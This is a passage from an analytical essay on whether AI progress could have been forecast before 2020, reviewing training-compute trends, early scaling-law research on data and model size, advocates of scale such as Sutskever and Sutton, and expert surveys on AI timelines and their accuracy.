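which Carey rounds up to 7 million. This is about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's total, or just under 12 doublings. Counting from July 2018, as Carey did, the trend would have reached it around the end of 2021, a few months before it became too expensive for the largest companies.

Estimates of the brain's speed ranged widely around the median, from 3 × 10^13 operations per second, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 10^25, for a simulation that included the brain's chemistry. By these estimates, a brain performs between 200 petaflop/s-days and 70 trillion petaflop/s-days of computation during childhood. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times the lower figure, and it could only play Go. Even a government with much cheaper hardware could not have afforded the higher figure.

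Carey also considered two harder milestones. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person 285 years at one game an hour without a break. Simulating a brain for that long would take 16 times as much compute as simulating a childhood, and on the trend that much would be available about 14 months later. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons over a billion years, would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, which was decades away on any assumption.

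Carey guessed that general AI would be easier than the evolution milestone suggests and could arrive before or after the milestone based on Go games. General intelligence probably takes more examples to learn than Go does, and simulating a brain may take far more computation than the brain itself performs. On the other hand, AlphaGo Zero started without any knowledge of human play, and the original AlphaGo had needed only about 160,000 human games for its first stage of training. As a simpler check, Carey suggested that anyone who thought general AI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to be more than six years away.

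These calculations gave a funder some reason to take the next few years seriously, because training compute could soon reach several published estimates of the brain's computation. But they were very little help in picking a date. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, and AlphaGo Zero showed that a system could exceed one of them without coming close to the brain's abilities.

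### Garfinkel's case for a slowdown

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could be a reason to expect slower progress. People in 2018 knew roughly what AI had achieved, so if they had underestimated how much compute went into it, they had overestimated how much progress each unit of compute produced. They had also overestimated how long compute could keep growing, because faster growth in spending reaches a limit sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that people usually draw the pessimistic conclusion in other fields. Drug companies spend exponentially more on research but still produce new drugs at a steady rate, which the industry regards as a serious problem.

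A reader who assumed that compute doubled every two years would have attributed the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to about two and a half doublings. Compute actually doubled about 18 times, so each doubling contributed only about a seventh as much progress as the reader thought. If spending then reached its limit and compute went back to doubling every two years, progress from compute would slow to about a seventh of its earlier rate.

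The argument is a sound correction for anyone who had already counted on high returns to compute, but it is less useful for predicting how good AI would be when the slowdown came. By Carey's figures, a large company could still increase compute about 7,000-fold before running out of money. That meant nearly 13 more doublings in around four years, about 70 percent as many as separated AlexNet from AlphaGo Zero. Garfinkel expected the result to be underwhelming, but the compute data alone could not show whether it would be. The argument also assumes that people could measure progress well enough to divide it by the number of doublings, but nobody in 2018 had a scale that covered both labeling photographs and playing Go.

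Garfinkel set out the main reply himself, in a footnote. Perhaps AI needs a certain absolute amount of compute to match most human abilities, and falls well short until it has that much. Low returns so far would then matter little, and faster growth would simply bring the date forward, say from ten years away to five. This reply has three premises:

- Somebody can estimate the necessary compute without relying on AI's past returns.
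- Compute will reach that level before growth becomes unaffordable.
- With that much compute, people could quickly train systems to do a large part of what humans can do.

Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three claims convincing, and Carey's figures support that doubt. The estimates of the necessary compute covered such a wide range that they were nearly useless as a forecast. On the median estimate, the trend would reach the necessary compute only just in time. The claim that compute would be nearly sufficient is close to the scaling hypothesis. Nobody could test it from a record of how much compute people used, because testing it requires measurements of how performance improves with scale. Researchers at Baidu and elsewhere had only begun to publish those.

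Weak premises can still imply a risk worth considering. A reader who gave each of the three an even chance of being true, and thought them independent, would have put the chance that all were true at one in eight. Garfinkel thought OpenAI's data should mainly change estimates of how soon "near-term" AI would come if it came at all, and should not make it seem much more likely. He also noted that the data covered only the best-funded projects. If progress depended more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the trend was little help in predicting it.

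### What happened after 2018

GPT-3 provides a simple test of the 2018 trend. It came out in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run should have grown by a factor of

2^(31/3.4) ≈ 550.

Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. Compute had therefore doubled about once between the two systems, while the trend predicted nine doublings. GPT-3 would have needed about 280 times as much compute to stay on the trend. A rough estimate puts the cost of its actual training run at $4.6 million, so the larger run would have cost about $1.3 billion.

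Later estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute make the stall look worse. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In the dataset behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), AlphaGo Zero used more compute than GPT-3, so the record did not rise between October 2017 and August 2021. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) likewise finds that after DeepMind's two large Go programs of 2017, no other model passed 10^23 operations until 2020.

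Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. For the five years that OpenAI had studied, their larger sample gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for those years, but it did not hold for the years that followed.

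A skeptical reader in 2018 could not easily have learned this from the data. The obvious test was to leave out AlphaGo Zero, which came from a single rich laboratory. The next-largest systems include Google's neural architecture search of November 2016, which designed networks automatically by trial and error. OpenAI estimated that it used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days of compute. The doubling time from AlexNet to that system is still about four months.

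Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had combined two trends. Most systems kept growing at about the same rate before and after 2017. From late 2015, a few very expensive projects, starting with AlphaGo, used far more compute than the rest, but their compute doubled only about every ten months. The addition of these projects made overall growth look faster. This explanation is plausible but somewhat fitted to the data, since they first picked out the large projects by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

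Epoch AI, which continued this work, suggested another cause in 2024. In the early 2010s, researchers used much less compute than they could easily have bought. Once they saw that larger networks worked, they quickly used more, until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not sure of this explanation either, but spending does seem to have stopped rising. Rough estimates collected by Sevilla and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar at $12 million in 2019, and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. OpenAI had named willingness to pay as a main driver of the trend, and it had gone down in these prominent projects.

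Training compute for language models grew rapidly while the overall record hardly moved. According to the table in the GPT-3 paper, the larger version of BERT used about 6 petaflop/s-days in October 2018. GPT-3 used about 590 times as much 19 months later, a doubling every two months, which was even faster than OpenAI's trend. Language models were catching up with the amount of compute that game-playing programs had already used, and Epoch AI finds that growth in language-model compute slowed at around the time of GPT-3. Someone who tracked only the largest training run of any kind would have seen a stall and missed the surge in language models, though it would have been a mistake to expect that surge to last.

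A better count was possible before 2020. Epoch AI checked what its later dataset would have shown just before GPT-3. Training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year among notable systems and 6.9 among the largest ones, compared with about 11 on OpenAI's trend. Extrapolating from GPT-3 with Epoch's wide range would have given a reasonable forecast for GPT-4 in 2023. Open Philanthropy later supported this kind of work, and was funding Sevilla by the time the 2022 paper came out.

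### The slump that did not come

Growth picked up again after GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. That is about four-fifths of Carey's median figure for a human childhood. The 2018 trend would have reached that figure more than three years earlier. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 3, compute doubled every 7.7 months on average.

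Many people had drawn the opposite lesson from the fast trend. Between about 2018 and 2021, some argued that training runs would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, that nobody would pay this, and that an AI winter (a long slump in funding and interest) would follow unless general AI came first. They drew a gloomier conclusion than Carey from the same calculation. As late as 2022, Lohn and Musser, whose work Sevilla and colleagues discuss, projected costs from the 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing.

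The slump did not come on that schedule because costs rose more slowly than assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, costs would not rise from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to Carey's $20 billion limit until around the beginning of 2027. The stall before GPT-3 had also given chip prices time to fall while spending stayed far below what the largest companies could afford.

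Anyone who still believed in 2020 that compute was doubling every 3.4 months would have thought that GPT-3 had taken hundreds of times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, when it had taken about twice as much. The reasoning that made Garfinkel pessimistic in 2018 supports optimism here, because anyone with this belief was underestimating how much progress each unit of compute could produce.

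## Were scaling laws visible before 2020?

Compute totals show how much laboratories put into their systems, but to judge the results, a funder needed measurements of how a system's error falls as its data, size or compute grows. Researchers had published such measurements for one language task by 2001, and for deep learning in four fields by the end of 2017. Anyone who read them could have predicted that larger language models would get better at predicting text, but it was much harder to predict what those models would be able to do.

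### Early learning curves

A learning curve plots a program's error or accuracy against the amount of training data. In 2001 most researchers who worked on language still trained and compared their programs on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studied the task of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so Banko and Brill could assemble a training set of a billion words, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task.

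In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill trained five kinds of program on growing amounts of text. Each tenfold increase in data raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, up to a billion words. The worst program did better with 20 million words than the best did with 1 million. A very simple program, which mainly counted the words on either side of each choice, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

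Earlier learning curves for language tasks had stopped at about a million words, where they seemed to level off. Banko and Brill drew one of these short curves and remarked that it might persuade someone that more data would bring only minor gains. A curve that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data looks nearly flat on a linear scale, so people could easily think that slow progress had stopped. But Banko and Brill also found that more data could not fix every mistake. Of those that one program still made after training on a billion words, 57 percent came from a lack of data, and 42 percent came from sentences that the program could not have got right with any amount of data, because it looked only at nearby words.

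Sixteen years later, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google did something similar with deep networks in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They noted that networks had grown larger and chips more powerful every year since AlexNet, while the largest standard set of training images had stayed at about a million. They used an internal Google collection of 300 million images, whose automatic labels were wrong about 20 percent of the time. They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of them, then adapted each network to tasks such as finding objects in a scene. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images and had not leveled off at 300 million.

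The gains were small for the effort. Training on all 300 million images took two months on 50 graphics chips. It raised the score for finding objects to 36.7 out of 100, from 34.3 with the standard set, which was 250 times smaller. Sun and colleagues called the improvements "modest" for exponential increases in data. They also found that a larger network gained more from the extra images than a smaller one, and suggested this as one reason why an earlier team, which had used older and smaller networks, saw no further improvement at 100 million images.

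### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, provided the best evidence before 2020. They worked at Baidu and tested translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field they expected the error ε to depend on the amount of training data D as

ε(D) = k × D^β,

where k is a constant and the exponent β is negative. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line, and β is its slope. Most earlier theory gave a β of −0.5 or −1, so that four times or twice as much data would halve the error.

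For each field, the researchers took a large dataset and one or more of the best available network designs. They shuffled the data and cut it into slices, each about twice the size of the one before. The smallest slice was in some cases a thousandth of the whole dataset. For every slice, they trained networks of many sizes, kept the one with the lowest error on a separate set of test examples, and plotted that error against slice size. The project used about 50 years of GPU time.

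The points fell close to straight lines in all four fields, but these were much shallower than theory had predicted, with exponents from about −0.07 to −0.35. The last column of the table follows from the exponent β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data.

| Field | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, predicting words | −0.0656 | about 39,000 times |
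| Language model, predicting characters | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image recognition | −0.309 | about 9 times |

The older results also fit the curves of Hestness and colleagues, who thought Banko and Brill's errors followed a power law and found it curious that Sun and colleagues had reported a logarithm. Over a 30-fold range of data, a logarithm and a shallow power law look almost the same. They differ over longer ranges because only the logarithm eventually passes 100 percent accuracy.

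Better designs reduced error but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew. For predicting words, the team compared a two-layer network, a four-layer version of it and a network with a quite different structure. The four-layer version was about 1.5 percent worse, but with more data all three improved at almost exactly the same rate. Changing the training procedure for the character model lowered its errors by about 5 percent, again without changing the rate of improvement. This supported the idea that scale matters more than cleverness, since a new design seemed to reduce error only once, while more data kept reducing it.

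That argument has a weakness, because on a shallow curve a single improvement in design can replace a lot of data. With an exponent of −0.0656, a design that lowered the loss by 10 percent would save a laboratory from collecting five times as much text. The team had also tried only a few designs in each field and had not tested the transformer, which was then six months old.

Hestness and colleagues expected the straight lines to hold only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With too little data, a network can only guess, and on ImageNet networks needed about 25 pictures of each kind of object to do better. With enough data, error stops falling at a minimum set by wrong labels and the randomness of the world. None of their real tasks had reached that minimum, but some of their largest networks had begun to show higher error than the line predicted. More careful tuning closed much of the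 gap for language models, and the team often ran out of memory before it could go further.

### A promise or a wall

The word model shows how differently people could read these results. To halve its loss, the data must grow by a factor of

2^(1/0.0656) ≈ 39,000.

The largest subset in the experiment contained 40 percent of a dataset of just under a billion words. Multiplying that by 39,000 gives more than 10 trillion words. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have seen this as a barrier to progress. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly.

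But halving the loss is an extreme goal. The best word models of the time had a loss of 3.37, which corresponds to giving the correct next word a probability of about 3.4 percent. Halving that loss would raise the probability to 18.5 percent, which may be impossible, since estimates of the randomness of English put the lowest possible loss at around 2.48, or about 8.4 percent. Getting from 3.37 to 2.48 takes only (3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066), or about 100 times as much data.

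In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) did this calculation for all the fields. They collected ambitious accuracy targets from specialists and from earlier estimates of the minimum error. Then they used the 2017 curves to work out how much more data and how much larger a network each target would require, and how long one pass through the data would take on a single fast chip.

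| Field | More data | Larger network | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, words | 100 times | 23 times | about 85 years |
| Language model, characters | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |
| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Image recognition | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

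The long training times for language are for a single chip, and laboratories train large models on many. Hestness and colleagues studied the word model in detail and found that, with a design that needed less computation, 2,048 chips could make one pass through the data in about a week.

A funder's analyst could also have converted these times into petaflop/s-days. The chip in the 2019 projection performs about 12.5 trillion useful operations per second, or 0.0125 petaflop/s. At that rate, one pass for the word model would take 31,000 days, or about 390 petaflop/s-days. That is roughly a fifth of the compute that, by OpenAI's estimate, a company had already used on the Go program AlphaGo Zero. By the same method, the character model needs about 44,000 petaflop/s-days, 12 times as much as GPT-3 later used. That much compute was out of reach in 2019 but well within the range that Carey's 2018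 calculation had allowed for large companies.

The projected word model had 23.8 billion parameters and would train on 77 billion words. GPT-3 exceeded both figures the following year. Someone without inside information could have seen that a model of this size was possible, but Hestness and colleagues were writing for computer hardware designers. They recommended chips with more memory and did not discuss how such a model might affect the wider world.

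### Predicting error from size and data together

The 2017 method had a practical drawback. To find the lowest error at each scale, the Baidu team had to train many large networks, which is the expense that a forecast should avoid. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tried to predict the error of a large network from small ones alone. They fixed in advance how a network would grow, mostly by making its layers wider, and kept all the other training settings the same. Their formula for the error of a network with N parameters and D training examples is, in its simplest form,

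ε(N, D) = a/D^α + b/N^β + c.

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited network size, and c is the error that remains however large both become. If the data stays fixed while the network grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the error levels off at a/D^α + c. This explains why people who enlarged only the network or only the dataset often saw the error level off. The full formula adds a correction for networks so small that they only guess.

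Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula on six image datasets and three language datasets. In the main test, they fitted it only to networks with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data, and used it to predict the errors of the larger networks. On average the predictions were off by 4.5 percent for ImageNet and 0.5 percent for WikiText-103. These averages understate the error a little, because predictions that were too high cancel out ones that were too low. The spread around them was 4.7 percentage points for ImageNet and 1.7 for WikiText-103, still very good for such a simple formula.

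However, the largest language model tested had only 41 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words, while GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion. A skeptic could accept the formula and still doubt that it would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

Kaplan and colleagues removed much of that doubt in January 2020. Their largest models were the size of GPT-2, and their trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, whereas the Baidu word models had covered only a 400-fold range of data. A laboratory could use the earlier curves to work out how much data to collect, and the new ones to work out how large a model to train and how low a loss it could reach with its compute budget. Rosenfeld and colleagues had come close to this. They pointed out that compute grows with N × D and showed how to find the mix of the two that reaches a given error with the least compute,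 but they had not tested the idea on large models.

Kaplan and colleagues also found an exponent of 0.095 for data, which means that halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data, rather than the 39,000 times implied by the 2017 exponent. The two teams used different texts, networks and ways of splitting up words, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a funder who relied on the 2017 exponent alone would have been too pessimistic about the returns to data.

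### From loss to abilities

All these curves predict an average error. For speech recognition, that is nearly the same as predicting usefulness, because a program that gets fewer characters wrong is a better product. The connection is much less clear for language models. Predicting the next word is rarely useful in itself, and no one had measured how reducing the error in those predictions affects skill at arithmetic, translation or programming.

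Gwern connects the two by arguing that a model first learns the easy regularities of text, such as spelling and common phrases, which bring large reductions in loss. It then has to learn the rare cases where a good guess requires knowledge or reasoning. For example, a sentence might say that a woman named Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes it. A model that always gets the pronoun right has a skill that a model guessing at random lacks, yet their average losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. (Loss is measured in bits when it is calculated with base-2 logarithms.) A model that predicted text as well as people do, at around 0.7 bits per character, would have to handle nearly everything that people write about.

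By this argument, a flat curve is less discouraging than it looks, because the last small reductions in loss may bring the most valuable abilities. The 2019 projection's target for character models was also 0.70 bits per character, so Hestness and colleagues had in effect estimated that a model would need 146 billion parameters to predict English about as well as a person. GPT-3 was a similar size, though this is partly a coincidence, since it is a different kind of network and reads tokens instead of characters.

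But the argument cannot show that a real model would get that far. Gwern never found it convincing before GPT-3, and lists several ways it could have failed. There might not have been enough text in the world to teach the subtle skills, or the network might have kept memorizing facts without learning to reason.

Even after GPT-3, the loss was far easier to predict than the abilities. In an essay, Gwern used the published curve to calculate that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what a model would gain from that improvement. On whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, Gwern wrote "Not that I know of". Gwern was following this research more closely than almost anyone outside the laboratories, so a funder is very unlikely to have found such a forecast in print.

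### The people who believed in scale

Some researchers expected the abilities to come but could not say when. Gwern distinguishes two versions of their view. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only a design that works at any size, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge with scale because it helps with the task. Under the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, general AI also needs enormous networks, but researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind, such as memory or planning. Someone who held the weak version in 2018 could accept every published power law and still expect decades of work.

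Ilya Sutskever, an author of the AlexNet paper and a co-founder of OpenAI, was the best-known believer in the strong version. In the summer of 2019 he said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things" (quoted by Gwern). He thought deep learning had started slowly because people had the ideas but lacked the data, the compute and the conviction that the ideas would work.

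Dario Amodei also belonged to this group, and had seen some of the evidence first-hand. He was the lead author of a 2016 Baidu paper on speech recognition, which Hestness and colleagues cite as an early case of error falling as a power law with more data. He was also one of Karnofsky's main technical advisers, so Open Philanthropy had unusually good access to a believer in scale, whether or not the two discussed scaling.

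The believers' confidence was not strong evidence in itself. Gwern describes OpenAI's strategy as a startup's bet. OpenAI could not match DeepMind's budget or staff, so it had little to lose by backing an idea that DeepMind doubted. An outsider could not easily distinguish OpenAI's confidence from any other startup's. Gwern also writes that the whole decade was easy to predict for anyone who "listened to the right people", but a funder in 2015 would have had to know who they were, and Gwern was a skeptic for years too.

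In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made the case for scale in a short and influential essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). It argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation win in the end by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge into their programs to get ahead. Then, in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available and a simpler method overtakes them.

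AlphaZero's defeat of a chess engine built on decades of hand-coded knowledge fits Sutton's account well. But his claim was about which methods win in the long run. It does not imply that the networks of 2019 were already the right general method, and it includes no timeline. A funder could agree with all of it and still hold a median estimate of 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI.

### The same trend as a limit

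In July 2020, two months after GPT-3, a team led by Neil Thompson at MIT published *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. The team agreed that progress had depended heavily on compute, but saw this as the problem because further progress would soon become unaffordable. They thought the field would have to find much more efficient methods or stagnate.

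"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" uses data from 1,058 research papers to compare the compute behind each system with its error rate. For ImageNet, compute rises with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes 2^9, or about 500, times as much. A cruder measure based on chips and training time gives about the fourteenth power. By that measure, reducing the error from 11.5 percent to 5 percent would take some 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion.

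This estimate is much less certain than it looks. Thompson and colleagues at MIT say that an exponential curve fits the data about as well as a power law, and on the exponential curve, the same improvement would cost 10^19 dollars, far more than the world's output. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had used the same 5 percent error target for images in 2019. Starting from a higher error of 19.4 percent, they projected that reaching it would take 81 times more data and a network 12 times larger, or only about 1,000 times more compute. The projections probably differ because the Baidu team increased data and network size together in controlled experiments, while the MIT team compared published systems that differed in many ways and mostly competed on the same million or so images.

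The MIT projections also vary widely between tasks. For translation and finding objects in pictures, the compute required rises with roughly the fiftieth power of performance, which would rule out any large improvement through scale. For answering questions about a passage, the exponent is only 7.7. On the power-law curve, cutting the error on that task from 4.6 percent to 2 percent would cost about $10 million, roughly twice the estimated cost of GPT-3's training run.

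## What did researchers and forecasters expect before 2020?

Learning curves don't show when AI might match people at most kinds of work, so a funder who wanted a date had to rely on people's forecasts. By the end of 2017, it could consult two large surveys, a few individual predictions and, with the right contacts, the private guesses of people close to the AI laboratories. The forecasts ranged from the early 2020s to the 22nd century.

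### Two surveys of experts

Two Oxford philosophers, Müller and Bostrom, ran the earlier survey in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version in 2014 and the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, assuming science continued without major disruption. The table gives the median answers.

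| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

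The overall median was as early as 2040 largely because 42 percent of the replies came from people at the general intelligence conferences, who had an obvious interest in the subject. The other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90 percent question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, far too few to show whether skeptics had stayed away.

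Open Philanthropy noticed these problems. According to its review of timeline surveys, now on Coefficient Giving's website, the most-cited authors, 29 people in all, were the only group in any of the surveys that researchers had chosen by an objective standard and that consisted mainly of ordinary AI scientists.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) improved on this considerably in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of 1,634 replied. The invitation did not mention the topic, which made self-selection by people with strong views less likely. The definition was also stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

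Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10 percent at 9 years and 50 percent at 45 years, or about 2061. The 50 percent point was 30 years away for researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those from North America, a gap that nobody has explained well. Highly cited and senior researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else. The median respondent also put a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

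Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked a wider range of specialists a similar question, using Müller and Bostrom's looser definition. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Non-experts, mostly readers of an article about a poker program, said 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

The 10 percent dates in these surveys were close, although someone who looked only at the median dates would have concluded that there was no hurry. The most-cited authors gave 2024 and the machine learning researchers about 2025, so a one-in-ten chance within a decade was a respectable opinion in 2016. Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew the results of the survey by Grace and colleagues, because it supported that survey.

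### How the wording changed the answers

Small changes in the question, however, moved the dates by decades. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw medians. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in how many years the chance would reach 50 percent, and the median answer was 40. They asked others for the chance within 40 years, and the median was 30 percent. Both questions concern the same probability, so the second median should have been about 50 percent.

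A second change made more difference. Some respondents first estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when machines could do every job. They gave even odds of machines doing every job within 90 years, while respondents asked about every task gave even odds within 40. Respondents put the chance within 20 years at 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all jobs. But a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for all jobs cannot be later. The median respondent also expected machines to take 50 years to replace AI researchers, ten years longer than other respondents expected them to take to beat humans at every task.

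The most likely explanation is that few researchers had a considered view. A third said they had thought about the subject only a little or very little. People who have thought little about a subject make up a number on the spot, and that number depends heavily on how the question is worded. A funder should therefore have treated 2061 as a rough summary of opinion that could be decades too early or too late.

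Researchers' answers about what drove progress were more informative. AI Impacts reports that the price of computing had fallen 20-fold in a decade, and that respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced if the price had fallen only fivefold. The median answer was 50 percent less, the same as for halving the progress in algorithms. So ordinary machine learning researchers already thought in 2016 that hardware contributed a lot to progress, two years before OpenAI published its compute trend.

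Researchers' long-range forecasts then barely changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019, after AlphaZero and GPT-2, in which researchers put the even-chance date at 2060, although they had brought forward several nearer milestones. A funder who waited for researchers to change their minds about the distant milestones would have had no signal before 2020.

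### How good were the near-term forecasts?

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. Levermore (2023) judged which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. The table compares some of these judgments with the survey's combined median forecasts.

| Milestone | Median wait from 2016 | Outcome |
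|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years | Not by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | Reached by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 years | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 years | Not by February 2023 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a person | 7.8 years | Reached by February 2023 |
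| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 years | Reached by February 2023 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 9.6 years | Not by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 years | Reached in 2025 |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the same list, calls the grading hard and subjective. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after Levermore's post, and few teachers would now say that AI cannot write a good history essay. The Angry Birds milestone may have remained unmet because no well-funded lab cared about it.

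By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If they had expected every milestone to take 50% longer, the score would have been 0.27. Levermore takes this as modest support for the experts.

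Someone who expected nine milestones to be reached, but had no idea which, and gave each a 28 percent chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers were right about the overall pace, but not much better than that person at predicting which milestones would be reached. Levermore finds that AI progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median forecast for the Putnam contest was 33.8 years. In November 2025, a little over nine years after the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The median forecast for routinely proving theorems worthy of a top journal, including choosing the theorems, was 43.4 years. By 2026 AI was proving theorems of that standard, though people often still chose the problem. The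 profession's forecasts for 2023 would have been a fairly good guide for a funder, but its forecasts for 2050 would have been badly misleading about at least mathematics.

### The Oxford estimates and the 2017 scare

Some people closer to the longtermist funders gave much earlier dates. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Eight people, including Ord but not Bostrom, each drew a curve showing how likely they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to exist by a given year. They did not see one another's curves. The years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of existing were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median was 2034, 17 years away.

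Ord published these figures in December 2025, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Ord thinks the estimates have held up well. They look better than the surveys so far, but seven of the eight dates are still in the future. Another commenter, titotal, points out that nobody can yet call anyone's AGI timelines bad, because AGI has not arrived.

In the same discussion, William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, recalls a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading machine learning researchers who worked on safety began to argue that AGI might be five years away. He describes them as remarkably insightful about scaling but clearly too aggressive about the date. AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy,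 expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill admits he was wrong about timelines then.

Ord's account is unusually good evidence because he was reading from curves drawn in 2017. MacAskill was relying on memory eight years later and got one detail slightly wrong, since DeepMind did not present AlphaZero until December 2017. Still, in both accounts, dates in the 2030s were ordinary in this circle. Open Philanthropy could have heard such dates because its advisers took part in these conversations. A donor outside the circle could not have read any of this until 2025.

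During the scare, the people with the best reasons also gave the least accurate date for AGI. A funder who took them literally would have planned for AGI in 2022, and one who dismissed them after 2022 passed would also have rejected their argument about scaling.

### Moravec and Legg

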